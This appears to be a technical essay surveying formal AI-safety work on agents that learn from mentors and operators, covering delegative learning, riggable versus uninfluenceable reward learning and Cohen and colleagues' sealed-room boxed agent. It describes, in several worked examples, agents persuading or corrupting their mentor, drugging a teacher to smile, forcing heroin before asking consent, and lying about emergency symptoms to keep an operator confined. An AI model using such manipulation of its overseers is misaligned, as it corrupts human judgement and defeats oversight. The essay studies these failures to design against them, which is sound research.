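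The same procedure does harm with the mentor of the running example. The agent repeatedly files nine reports and then delegates, leaving the mentor one report short of being persuaded. The mentor files that last report one time in ten, so after ten such delegations the chance that it has been persuaded is about 65%. Both calculations are inferences from the algorithm, not results in Kosoy's work.

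The theorem therefore requires a mentor who recognises every step that would spoil its own judgement and never takes one. Kosoy calls this unrealistic for people. The theorem also assumes that the mentor can already avoid every catastrophe, so it doesn't suit the use that interests Kosoy most, an AI system that prevents catastrophes people can't prevent themselves.

### Corruption as a matter of degree

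Real influence is rarely all or nothing. A related setting, delegative inverse reinforcement learning (DIRL), allows for partial corruption. In this setting, as Kosoy describes it, only the mentor can see the reward. *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* gives each action a number L, which measures the mentor's reluctance to take it:

P(action) = exp(−β × L) × P(the mentor's most likely action)

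where β measures how sharply the mentor's choices respond to reluctance. An action that the mentor would never take has infinite L. Roughly, the theorem requires that along any course of action, the mentor's total reluctance is at least as large as the total value lost, with later steps discounted and the horizon taken to be long. The mentor may behave arbitrarily after corruption if every route there includes an action with infinite L.

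If corruption makes the mentor understate losses by only some amount δ at each step, finite reluctance is enough, but the mentor must show it before the corruption begins. For example, with a horizon of 100 steps, β = 100, δ = 0.001 and a single, otherwise harmless step that corrupts the mentor, the extra reluctance needed is about 0.1. The mentor must then be about 21,000 times less likely to take that step than its most likely action, so taking it once in a thousand steps would be too often.

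The theorem also requires β to grow faster than the horizon to the power 2/3, which rules out the mentor in the running example. The sound mentor is nine times less likely to file a report than to work carefully, so each report has an L of ln 9/β, and ten reports total about 22/β. The shortcut that follows loses about 0.49, which is more than that total once β exceeds about 45. If β were exactly the horizon to the power 2/3, it would reach 45 at a horizon of about 300 steps.

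A mentor with fixed habits can therefore be careful enough for a short-sighted agent but not for a far-sighted one. As the agent's horizon grows, the mentor must become less and less likely to take the steps that lead to its own corruption, or never take them.

### Asking only in unfamiliar states

Plaut and colleagues' agent asks when the current state is far from those it knows. It uses the answer as a guide to nearby states, whereas Kosoy's agent uses each answer to choose between whole hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues assume that an action that is good in one state remains good in similar ones. This lets them prove that both the regret and the number of queries grow more slowly than the number of steps, even when some mistakes are permanent.

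When the agent applies the mentor's answer from one state to another, it also applies that answer at a later time, so this step requires a fixed mentor. In a simplified version of the design, suppose that a single number between 0 and 100 describes the state, and that the agent asks whenever it is more than 5 away from every state it has asked about. It can then ask at most 20 times. If someone persuades the mentor after the fifteenth question, the first 15 answers are sound, but up to five later answers may recommend the shortcut.

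The agent has no reason to ask again in states it already knows, so a persuaded mentor can't overturn the early answers, whereas in Kosoy's design one answer can eliminate every correct hypothesis. But the late answers last just as long. If the persuaded mentor recommends the shortcut at state 60, the agent may follow that advice anywhere between 55 and 65 and never ask there again, even if the mentor later recovers.

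The mentor in this design only demonstrates an action, so a bad answer does no damage until the agent acts on it. This leaves room for a check that Kosoy's design lacks. For example, before using the answer, the agent could ask a second person the same question, or ask the mentor again after a delay. Either check would add queries that the existing bound on their number doesn't cover, and would help only if the agent's behavior hadn't influenced the second person, or the mentor at the later time, in the same way.

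Adding the mentor's condition to the state description has mixed results. If the state includes the number of consecutive reports, and counts of nine and ten are close together, an agent that first asked at nine will reuse the sound answer at ten instead of asking the persuaded mentor. An agent that first asked at ten will store the mentor's shortcut and may then use it at nine, where the mentor would have advised careful work. The designer can prevent this by increasing the distance between the two counts, but then the agent has to ask at ten, where the mentor's answer is wrong.

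## Checking whether the agent can steer what it learns from the answers

When the mentor in the running example takes the shortcut, Kosoy's agent counts that as evidence that the shortcut is safe, even though the agent's own reports persuaded the mentor to take it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives two conditions for checking whether an agent can steer what it learns in this way. The paper states them for an agent that learns its objective from people, like Armstrong's earlier agent that asks about cakes and deaths, but with some changes they also apply to a mentor who supplies actions.

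### Learning an objective while acting on it

In this setting, the agent takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each one. The record of the whole run is a complete history. A reward function gives a number to every complete history. A learning process gives, for every complete history, the probability that each reward function is the right one. The value of a policy is therefore

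value = sum over complete histories *h* of P(*h* | policy) × (sum over reward functions R of P(R | *h*) × R(*h*))

The agent's actions affect the history, and the history affects which reward function scores it. An agent that maximises this value can gain by doing the task better or by arriving at a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who can ask either the mother or the father for career advice. The parent says "banker" or "doctor", and the child accepts that answer as final. The banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1, because a banker's rewards come more easily. There are four possible worlds, one for each combination of what the mother and the father would say.

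### The two conditions

A learning process is uninfluenceable if its result depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't change. Formally, there must be a rule that gives each reward function a probability P(R | μ) in each possible world μ, such that for every complete history *h*

P(R | *h*) = sum over μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | *h*)

The agent then learns about its objective only by learning which world it is in.

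A learning process is unriggable if the agent can't change its expected result. The result is the average of the reward functions the process might arrive at, weighted by their probabilities. From any point in the run, the expected value of this average must be the same whatever policy the agent follows from there.

The agent can still affect how much it learns. Armstrong's introduction to the paper, *Learning and manipulating learning*, gives the example of a tossed coin that determines the reward function. If the agent looks at the coin, it becomes certain of the result, which is equally likely to be heads or tails. If it doesn't look, its belief stays at 50–50. The expectation is the same either way, so looking is allowed. If the agent can set the coin to heads, the expectation changes and the process is riggable.

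Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the proof is short. Let *g* be the history so far and π the policy that the agent follows from there. The expected final probability of a reward function R is

sum over *h* of P(*h* | *g*, π) × P(R | *h*)

= sum over μ of P(R | μ) × (sum over *h* of P(*h* | *g*, π) × P(μ | *h*))

= sum over μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | *g*)

The first step substitutes the definition of uninfluenceable and changes the order of the sums. The second uses the fact that a Bayesian learner's expected future probability for any hypothesis equals its present probability. The last line doesn't contain π, so no policy can change the expectation.

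### The same questions under three sets of beliefs

Whether the child's learning process meets these conditions depends on what the child believes about the parents before asking.

| Child's initial beliefs | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
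| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If a child's parents agree on the right career, the answer is already a fact about the world, and the child can learn it by asking either parent. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child learns nothing by asking, because choosing whom to ask determines the career.

When all four combinations are equally likely, the child can't push the expected answer in either direction, but the answer still isn't a fact about the world. In one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the mother says "banker", the child becomes certain of the banker reward function while this world is still possible, so an uninfluenceable process would have to give "banker" probability 1 in this world. If the father says "doctor", the child becomes certain of the doctor reward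 function while this world is still possible, so the same process would also have to give "banker" probability 0 in it, which is a contradiction.

This middle case is fragile because the process is unriggable only if the two worlds in which the parents disagree are equally likely. In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, Armstrong supposes that the child finds a parent's diary before asking. If, for example, the diary raises the chance that the mother will say "banker" to 80% and leaves the father's at 50%, asking the mother is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 and asking the father is worth 5.5. The child then has a reason to ask the mother that has nothing to do with her judgement. If the parents had agreed in advance, the diary would have changed the expected answer from both of them equally.

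### What the partial converse gives

Theorem 4 in Armstrong and colleagues' paper is a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable process, possibly with a larger set of possible worlds, that gives the same probabilities for every observation and the same expected reward function after every complete history. The two processes therefore have the same optimal policies.

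The essay on unriggable processes illustrates this with a ghost that possesses whichever parent the child decides to ask and gives its own opinion. The child sees "banker" or "doctor" with the same probabilities as when the parents' opinions were independent, but the answer now depends only on the ghost's opinion, whichever parent the child asks. This makes the process uninfluenceable, although nothing the child can observe has changed.

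The equivalent process may need worlds that can't exist. In a variant from the paper's appendix, both parents write down their answers before the child chooses, and the child sees both afterwards. Here the equivalent process needs 16 possible worlds, and in 12 of them the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. So a proof that a process is unriggable doesn't show that the agent is learning about anything real.

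In the chess example of Armstrong and colleagues, an agent meets the weaker condition and still reverses its own goal. A coin flip decides whether the agent plays white, with a reward of 1 if white wins, or black, with a reward of 1 if black wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions but not the sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. The agent will make the swap because deliberately losing a competitive game is much easier than winning one.

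An agent with a mentor could do something similar by switching what "yes" and "no" mean. Suppose it expects the mentor to approve a plan half the time, and it can choose whether "yes" means "carry on" or "stop". The choice doesn't affect how often it expects to carry on, but it does affect whether it carries on when the mentor wanted it to.

### Giving up reward with certainty

A riggable process can lead the agent to act against every objective it might have. Armstrong and colleagues define a policy as sacrificing reward with certainty if another policy is guaranteed to do better by every reward function the process could arrive at.

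Suppose, in the riggable case, that asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever reward function turns out to be right. A child who asks the father ends up with the doctor reward function and scores 1. A child who asks the mother ends up with the banker reward function and scores 10 − 1 = 9, so the child asks her. Yet asking the father would have scored higher under both reward functions, with 10 instead of 9 under the banker reward function and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor reward function.

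Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. They also prove (Theorem 7) that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Nothing in the structure of a riggable process therefore prevents such a loss, and whether one occurs depends on which rewards the designer has attached to the answers. Without the 1-point penalty, for example, the child loses nothing by asking the mother.

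### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the example on a 4 × 3 grid. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother is two squares east. The square to the north holds money, which gives 10 under the banker reward function, and the square to the south holds a stethoscope, which gives 1 under the doctor reward function. Every turn reduces the reward by 0.1. If the agent asks nobody, each reward function keeps a probability of one half.

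The experiment compared a standard agent, which learns from whichever parent it asks first, with a counterfactual agent, which learns from what the mother would say if asked. Both agents were trained with Q-learning, a simple method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state, and each set-up was repeated 1,000 times. The mother's answer was treated as correct.

| Agent's initial beliefs | What the standard agent does | Score by its own count | True score | Counterfactual agent's score |
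|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

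The standard agent makes a five-turn trip to hear the mother's answer even when it already knows she will say "banker", because only her actual answer makes the banker reward function certain. The trip sacrifices reward with certainty, since going straight to the money, as the counterfactual agent does, is better under both reward functions.

When both parents will say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking. Until it asks, it counts the money at half value, or 5, which is more than the stethoscope could give it. Armstrong's earlier agent refused to ask about cakes and deaths for the same reason.

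When all four combinations are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. Half the time he disagrees with the mother, and the agent gets only the −0.3 penalty for its three turns. Otherwise it gets 5.2, so its average reward is 2.45.

These scores can be checked by hand from the rules of the grid. The simulation also shows that a simple learning algorithm finds these policies, although slowly when all four combinations are equally likely. The standard agent's score of 2.45 depends on treating the mother as correct. If the father were treated as correct instead, the same behaviour would score 5.2. So the experiment shows that the agent picks its source for convenience, but it can't show which source the agent should trust.

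### Learning from what the mentor would have said

Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by a method that Armstrong and colleagues call counterfactual. The designer chooses a default policy. For each possible world, the agent works out which histories the default policy would have produced there, and what the original process would have learned from them:

P(R | μ) = sum over complete histories *h* of P(*h* | default policy, μ) × P(R | *h*)

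The result depends only on the world and the default policy, so the agent's actual behaviour can't change it. In the gridworld, the default policy was to go to the mother, so the counterfactual agent learned from her.

Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with instructions about an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't influence its objective. If the instruction is about what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the message itself. If it is about what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody turned the agent on, the agent can still write its own message but learns nothing about its objective from that message.

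Armstrong and colleagues point out that two of the designs by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues are uninfluenceable by this definition. One, now called direct learning, treats feedback as evidence. The other, the counterfactual method, relies on a fixed safe policy.

In direct learning, the designer must specify how people's answers relate to what they want, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn this relation from data. Designers often assume that people pursue their goals more or less rationally, but Everitt, Hutter and colleagues warn that this doesn't describe answers the agent has tampered with. Suppose a direct learner assumes that the mentor in the running example is always sincere and sound. It has no incentive to file ten reports, but if it happens to file them, it will believe the persuaded mentor's advice. So an uninfluenceable process ensures only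 that the agent doesn't expect to steer the result, and the agent's behaviour can still lead to a wrong conclusion.

Counterfactual learning avoids this problem if the agent can learn how people respond to different treatment, and if people's responses are the same in the real and hypothetical histories.

### From objectives to actions

The rest of the comparison with mentors is an inference from these definitions, not a result in the papers. The proof that uninfluenceable implies unriggable doesn't depend on R being a reward function. R can also be the mentor's advice for a particular situation, such as what to do at an ordinary step of the running example. The learning process is then unriggable if the expected advice is the same whatever the agent has done.

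By this test, learning from the mentor's present answer is riggable, because ten reports change the expected advice.

The test gives the opposite result if the agent learns the mentor's whole rule for answering after any history, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does. That rule is a fixed fact about the mentor, so learning it is uninfluenceable. But the agent can still choose which part of the rule applies, so uninfluenceability gives no protection here.

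Armstrong describes the same problem for reward functions in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*. Suppose an AI can perform an operation only with the patient's consent. Its reward function rewards operating if the patient consents and leaving the patient alone otherwise. The reward function is fixed, so the AI has no learning process to steer, but it gains by talking the patient into consenting.

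In a harder case from the same essay, a person would refuse heroin if asked, but would endorse it after an AI had forced it on them. If the AI knows both facts and assumes that people know and express their own preferences, it can explain both with a single reward function that values heroin only for people who have already been forced to take it. Under that reward function, the best policy is to force heroin on the person before asking.

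The essay began as a reply to comments by Rohin Shah and another reader. Shah answered that he had claimed only that an agent following the best policy for a fixed prior over reward functions won't rig the learning process relative to that prior. He agreed that a bad prior or a bad rule for updating it can still lead to bad behaviour. Both sides therefore agree that the formal condition isn't enough, and differ mainly over whether to call the remaining problem rigging. When an agent learns from a mentor, a designer should therefore apply the test to the advice for a given state of the task, not to the mentor's complete rule.

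The counterfactual method removes one incentive in the running example. Earlier, an agent that scored 1 for each action matching the mentor's gained by persuading the mentor when the discount was above about 0.988. The counterfactual score instead compares each action with what the mentor would have done if the agent had always worked carefully. Ten reports then earn 0.1 each and the agent can never average more than 0.9 afterwards, so careful work is better at every discount.

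The same change would strengthen a guarantee of matching the mentor. If the agent is compared with the mentor as they would have been under careful work, the standard stays at 0.5 after the ten reports instead of falling to 0.099, and an agent that follows the persuaded mentor fails to meet it. But the standard still falls to 0.01 in the trap, because no mentor can do better there. To prevent that, the guarantee must also measure value from the first step, as Kosoy's does.

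This achieves less for actions than for objectives, because a reward function covers every possible outcome, while a mentor's answer covers only the situation in which someone asks. If the agent has reached a state that the default policy would never reach, the default history contains no answer to copy. The agent has to estimate what the uninfluenced mentor would say about a state that this mentor would never have seen.

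In some designs, such as Kosoy's and Cohen and Hutter's, the mentor carries out the actions it supplies. A persuaded mentor then takes the shortcut, whatever the agent believes the hypothetical mentor would do. The counterfactual method can help only if the mentor demonstrates an action and the agent decides whether to use it, as in the design of Plaut and colleagues.

### Choosing a default

The default policy determines whose judgement the agent learns from, and a poor default can itself influence the mentor. In the running example, careful work and reports earn the same reward, so a designer might choose a default that picks between them at random. Within 1,000 steps, this default has about a 39% chance of filing ten reports in a row, after which the counterfactual mentor would recommend the shortcut.

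A default of doing nothing avoids that danger, but it also prevents the agent from benefiting from anything the mentor could have learned from it. Suppose the shortcut is harmless and yields 0.9 every time, and ten accurate reports would let the mentor discover this. An agent that learns from what the mentor would have said without the reports will keep getting 0.5. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues acknowledge a related drawback, that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. For example, a user who saw the agent cause an unexpected accident might tell it to stop, but under the default there would have been no accident and no such instruction.

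Carroll and colleagues compare eight natural definitions of alignment for people whose preferences can change. They find that each one either may allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical, and suggest that any objective involves such a trade-off. The designer of a counterfactual method faces a similar choice between a default that may itself influence the mentor and one that prevents the mentor from learning.

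### Evidence about a mentor who doesn't exist

Once the agent departs from the default, it can no longer observe the mentor whose advice it is supposed to follow. It has to infer that advice from the mentor it now has, and what it infers depends on which kinds of influence it considers possible.

Suppose the agent considers two kinds of mentor. A persuadable mentor never recommends the shortcut until the agent has filed ten reports in a row, and always recommends it afterwards. A steady mentor recommends it one time in five, whatever the agent does. The agent initially gives the persuadable mentor a probability of 1%. It files ten reports and asks for a demonstration, and the mentor, who is in fact persuadable, recommends the shortcut. This answer is five times as likely from a persuadable mentor who has read ten reports as from a steady one, so the probability of the persuadable mentor rises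 to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 4.8%

The agent therefore estimates that an uninfluenced mentor would recommend the shortcut about 19% of the time, when the true figure is zero.

Suppose the agent had asked 20 times before filing any reports and had never heard "shortcut". If it then heard the same answer after the ten reports, it would assign a probability of about 81% to the mentor being persuadable, and the estimate would drop to about 4%. Answers that the agent collects before it has had much influence are therefore especially valuable, so a designer can schedule questions early. Early questions don't help if the agent's hypotheses leave out persuadable mentors, because the agent will then treat a persuaded mentor's answer as ordinary evidence, however many questions it has already asked.

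### Defining "asking"

A process that learns by asking a parent needs definitions of "asking" and "parent". Armstrong and colleagues point out that defining these terms could require solving the symbol grounding problem, the problem of connecting the symbols in a program to the things they stand for. They leave that problem outside the scope of their paper.

*Rigging is a form of wireheading* gives an example in which the agent's influence over what it learns depends on how its actions are defined. A bot controls access to the secret parts of a forum and earns reward for admitting users who know the password. If the bot can only send a fixed message asking for the password, it can't influence who knows it. If it can send any message, it can earn more reward by telling every user the password and then admitting them.

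If the agent writes its own questions, it can persuade the mentor as it can the forum's users, since a question can be as persuasive as a report. A fixed question form prevents this, but the agent still chooses when to ask and what the mentor experiences beforehand. Decoupled feedback, in which people judge hypothetical situations instead of the one the agent has brought about, reduces the influence of those experiences on what the mentor is judging.

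Rules for choosing whom to believe can also be riggable even when they look reasonable. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, an AI wants to know whether people prefer cake or death, and can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. It plans to accept the truthful guard's answer once it is 99% sure which guard that is. If it is 98% sure and expects the truthful guard to say "cake", but finds death easier to provide, it gains by never reaching 99% or by taking control of the guard first. Armstrong adds that combining Bayesian updating with function approximation, as any practical learner must, also breaks the conditions and may be exploitable.

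### Changing the process while it runs

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify as it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make a process uninfluenceable, its designers have to settle in advance what counts as evidence and whose answers matter. This is a serious drawback for designs with a mentor, because one reason to keep a person involved is to correct mistakes that nobody foresaw. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for "almost unriggable" processes that are easier to specify and to change, but they don't define the term.

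Everitt, Hutter and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent uses an uninfluenceable process but plans as if that process will never change. The agent then has no reason to resist a change or to bring one about. If the process starts causing problems, the user can replace it with one that returns the current reward function. In the running example, a person could use this to update the default after learning that the shortcut is safe. But the agent also has no reason to protect that person's judgement, so it may file ten reports for some unrelated reason, and the person, now persuaded, could then change the process.

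Meeting both conditions also doesn't guarantee that the agent won't manipulate people. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an agent with one fixed reward function, which measures how much its teacher smiles. The agent can't change this function, so the learning process is unriggable and, by the definition above, uninfluenceable too. Yet the agent has a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling. The commenter concludes that the formal approach is probably a dead end without further constraints that separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment. A causal influence diagram that includes the mentor's disposition makes that separation explicit. It shows a path from the agent's actions through the teacher's mind to the reward, and neither condition rules out that path.

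## Sealing the operator in with the agent

The boxed agent of Cohen and colleagues can gain reward by influencing the operator's mind, and the design tries to block every other route. The operator and the computer share a sealed room, and opening the door ends the episode, so the agent has no more reward to gain from its words by the time they can affect the outside world. The design protects people outside the room from an agent that would take control of its own reward, but it protects the operator much less.

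### The room and the door

Each of the agent's actions is text that appears on a screen. The operator reads it, types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has a fixed number of steps, and the agent tries to maximise its total undiscounted reward for the current episode alone. The computer has no connection to the outside and runs a formally verified operating system, one mathematically proven to work as specified.

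The room has one door. When the operator presses the button to open it, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent gets a reward of 0 and an empty reply for every step that remains. The operator can then leave. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode.

Cohen and colleagues sketch a room that they think a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded in turn by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum and another concrete box with a Faraday cage, which blocks radio waves. The computer is in the inner concrete wall, so the operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware, and types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation. The hardest signal to stop is vibration through the glass box's support. They propose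 damping it and masking what remains with random noise, but leave the engineering unsolved.

Cohen and colleagues include an operator because nobody knows how to score some tasks automatically, such as constructing a good argument, not because a person makes the design safer. If a machine can score the result, it can replace the operator, and the agent then has nobody in the room to influence. Cohen (2019) gives the example of equipment that builds a protein from the agent's text, measures one of its properties and sets the reward accordingly. The example comes from *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an online post that invited criticism of an early version of the design. He adds that replacing the operator this way makes the tightness of the box matter even more.

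### Where the mentor sits

The operator gives the rewards in every episode. In some episodes, which Cohen and colleagues call exploratory, a different person, the mentor, chooses every action.

The paper doesn't specify where the mentor sits, and its plan of the room shows only one person in the glass box. The mentor's policy takes the whole history as input, including the current episode, so the mentor must at least be able to read the screen and the operator's replies as they appear.

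Putting the mentor either inside or outside the sealed room causes a problem. If the mentor sits outside, text has to cross the wall in both directions during exploratory episodes. The agent can't use the link then, because it chooses nothing in those episodes, but the builders must be sure that the link is disabled in all others. If the mentor sits inside, the mentor and the operator can talk. The history doesn't record their conversation, so the mentor may act on information that the agent can't see, as in the example of the button and the hidden hazard. A second sealed room, joined to the first only by a text link, would avoid both problems, though this is an inference from the design, not a proposal in the paper.

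### When the mentor takes over

Like the pessimistic agent, the boxed agent assigns probabilities to world-models and mentor-models, but it plans with only the single most probable world-model. At the start of each episode, it works out how much it would expect to learn if the mentor ran the episode. The measure is the KL divergence between its beliefs afterwards and its beliefs now, averaged over what it expects to see. Then

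probability that the mentor takes over = min(1, η × expected information gain)

where η is a constant that the designer chooses.

The agent can become more likely to hand over control just after its own reports have changed the mentor's mind. Suppose the agent in the running example thinks its mentor is equally likely to be always sound or persuadable. Before anyone has filed ten reports in a row, both kinds of mentor would behave nearly the same way, so a handover would teach the agent almost nothing. Once the agent has filed ten, one exploratory episode would reveal which kind it has, an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. With η at 0.1, the agent then hands over with a probability of about 7% per episode. This calculation applies the paper's formula to the invented example.

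Theorem 1 limits how long the agent goes on asking. If *p* is the handover probability in each episode, then

expected sum of *p*² over all episodes ≤ η × H / (w_mentor × w_world)

Here H is the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs, roughly the number of nats it has to learn to become certain, and the two *w*s are the initial probabilities of the true mentor-model and the true world-model. The proof counts information:

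1. The agent expects to learn at least *p* times the gain from a handover in each episode.
2. Since *p* is at most η times that gain, it expects to learn at least *p*²/η.
3. It can't expect to learn more than H in total, so by its own beliefs the expected sum of *p*² is at most η × H.
4. The true pair of models holds a share w_mentor × w_world of those beliefs, so the real sum can be larger than this only by a factor of one over that share.

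With η at 0.1, H at 20 nats and both initial probabilities at 0.01, the limit is 20,000, so the expected number of episodes in which the agent hands over with a probability of 10% or more is at most two million. The theorem doesn't limit the total number of handovers. A handover probability of 1/n in episode n would satisfy it and still give the mentor turns forever, as with the pessimistic agent.

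Cohen chose a human to do the exploring because an agent that explored by itself would be dangerous. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, he writes that an agent curious enough to test everything would have to try killing everyone to see whether that was rewarding.

Theorems 2 and 3 show that the agent's predictions for each episode become accurate, both for what would happen if the mentor were in charge and for what happens when the agent is. Theorem 4, the human-level result, follows from this and states that, with probability 1, any shortfall of the agent's expected reward for the episode below the mentor's shrinks to zero. The standard is the mentor's reward from the present history, so the standard falls when the mentor gets worse, as it does for the pessimistic agent.

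Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to do far better than the mentor, because it draws the best possible inferences from everything the operator shows it. But Theorem 4 compares rewards, which the operator gives. If the operator has come to give the maximum reward for anything, the agent and the mentor both receive it, and the theorem holds even if neither does useful work.

### Why influence outside the room earns nothing

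If the agent persuades the operator to leave and help it take control of a bank or a laboratory, the operator has to open the door first, which ends the episode. The agent's rewards for that episode are then final, and it doesn't value rewards from later episodes. In the causal influence diagram for the room, no path leads from the agent's actions through the outside world to the current episode's rewards, so the agent has no control incentive on the outside world.

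The same rule gives the agent a reason to keep the operator in the room. Wei Dai, a commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, imagines an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, the agent does better by saying no, because an operator who hears yes will leave. For example, in a 20-step episode, an agent that lies and gets a reward of 0.5 per step earns 10 in total, while an agent that honestly says yes earns only 1 if the operator enters a reward of 1 and goes to hospital. Dai later suggested that the operator could enter one reward for the whole episode, which would remove the reason to prolong it, and Cohen agreed that this would work.

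### The number in the computer's memory

The agent plans with a world-model it has learned, so the diagram doesn't determine what the agent will do. As described earlier, the reward in that model may depend on the number in the computer's memory, which would give the agent a reason to get the memory altered after the operator leaves. Experience can't rule this model out if nobody has ever altered the memory.

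Cohen and colleagues therefore change the agent's starting beliefs. Each world-model is a program for a Turing machine, an idealised computer that stores data in cells on a tape. Their machines have two working tapes. One is unlimited, but the machine can use it only between episodes. During an episode, when the machine has to produce the rewards, its only working tape is the other one, which has ℓ cells. A world-model's starting probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β lies between 0 and 1. This β sets the memory penalty and is unrelated to the β that sets the pessimistic agent's caution.

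A model of the room needs the limited tape only for the room. It can compute what happened in the outside world on the unlimited tape after the episode ends. A model in which the reward depends on what the operator does after leaving must predict those events before it produces the reward, which takes extra cells on the limited tape. If it takes 1,000 extra cells and β is 0.9, the penalty multiplies the model's starting probability by 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶.

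In the formal result, a world-model is benign if its rewards track some feature of the real world that the current episode's actions can't affect through events outside the room. It is ε-accurate if its probabilities for the whole future under the agent's actual policy differ from the true ones by at most ε. The Space Requirements Assumption is that, for small enough ε, every ε-accurate model that isn't benign uses more space than the true model.

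Theorem 5 states that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1. The proof combines three facts:

1. With probability 1, the agent's most probable model is ε-accurate from some episode on.
2. By the assumption, an ε-accurate model that isn't benign uses more space than the true one.
3. If β is small enough, the most probable model very probably uses no more space than the true one from some episode on.

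The agent can't keep returning to models that aren't benign, because one of them would eventually have to use both more space than the true model and no more space than it. The theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the same discussion that the theorem doesn't need special treatment of memory. His comment concerned an early version of the design, but it applies here too. Whenever the agent acts on a false belief about its reward and the prediction fails, that belief loses probability, so the agent can act on it only finitely many times and the problem disappears in the limit. Cohen replied that he wanted a guarantee that doesn't depend on the agent trying dangerous plans first.

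Christiano's argument also requires the dangerous plans to fail. If the operator altered the memory and the agent received the altered number, the experience would confirm the belief. That is a good reason to want the penalty, even though it makes no difference in the limit the theorem describes.

### How strong the assumption is

A penalty strong enough to be useful slows learning. Suppose the starting probability of a world-model is β^ℓ times a separate weight for its program, and the true program has a weight of one in a million. Keeping the chance of failure below 1% by the argument behind the third fact then requires a β of about 10⁻⁸ or less. Even if the room takes only 1,000 cells to model, the true world-model starts out about 10⁸⁰⁰⁰ times less probable than it would be without the penalty. The agent needs about 18,400 nats of evidence to make up for that, and the limit on handovers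 in Theorem 1 grows by the same factor. These figures are worked out from the proof and do not appear in the paper.

The definition of a benign model may also be too generous. Between episodes, a model could work out which sentence would lead the operator to alter the memory later, and carry only that sentence into the episode. An 80-character sentence takes 640 cells at 8 bits per character. The model then predicts a reward of 1 whenever the sentence appears on the screen. Whether it appears there is a feature of the room, so on a literal reading the model counts as benign. An agent that planned with it would still show the operator the sentence. Cohen and colleagues allow any function of the state of the world to be a feature if it has a value between each pair of actions. They would have to restrict this further for the theorem to mean what they intend. This too is an inference from the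 definitions.

The only data offered for the assumption come from the public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of simple simulated tasks. For each of ten tasks, Cohen and colleagues picked the neural network with the smallest memory among the agents that scored above the median. They measured memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer, and task size by the number of variables in the task's state. The widths range from 8 to 24 in tasks with two to four variables, and are 400 and 1,600 in the two tasks with 24 variables. The rank correlation between memory and task size, calculated from the published table, is about 0.9.

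This is weak support for the assumption. The two largest tasks have the same number of variables, but their networks differ in width by a factor of four, so something other than size matters a great deal, perhaps the difficulty of the task or the programmer's habits. Several of the networks are also model-free, meaning they learn which action to take without predicting what the task will do next. Their width shows how much memory is needed to act well, whereas the assumption is about the memory needed to predict.

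The assumption also concerns every accurate model of one room, whereas ten different tasks can show only a tendency. Cohen and colleagues don't claim to have settled the matter. They suggest comparing a task with a larger one that contains it, as a test of the assumption requires, but they found no existing data of that kind.

### Persuading the operator before the door opens

In the running example, suppose the operator gives the rewards in the original table until ten reports in a row persuade them, and then 1 at every step whatever the agent does. The agent adds up its rewards for one episode. Each step of careful work earns 0.5, as does each of the ten reports.

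| Steps in the episode | Careful work throughout | Ten reports, then full marks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 11 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 20 | 10 | 15 |
| 100 | 50 | 95 |

In a ten-step episode, the agent is indifferent, because persuasion takes all ten steps. In any longer episode, it prefers persuasion. With 20 steps, it would still prefer persuasion even if each report earned almost nothing, because the ten later steps alone are worth as much as 20 steps of careful work. The box doesn't change this, because everything happens inside it.

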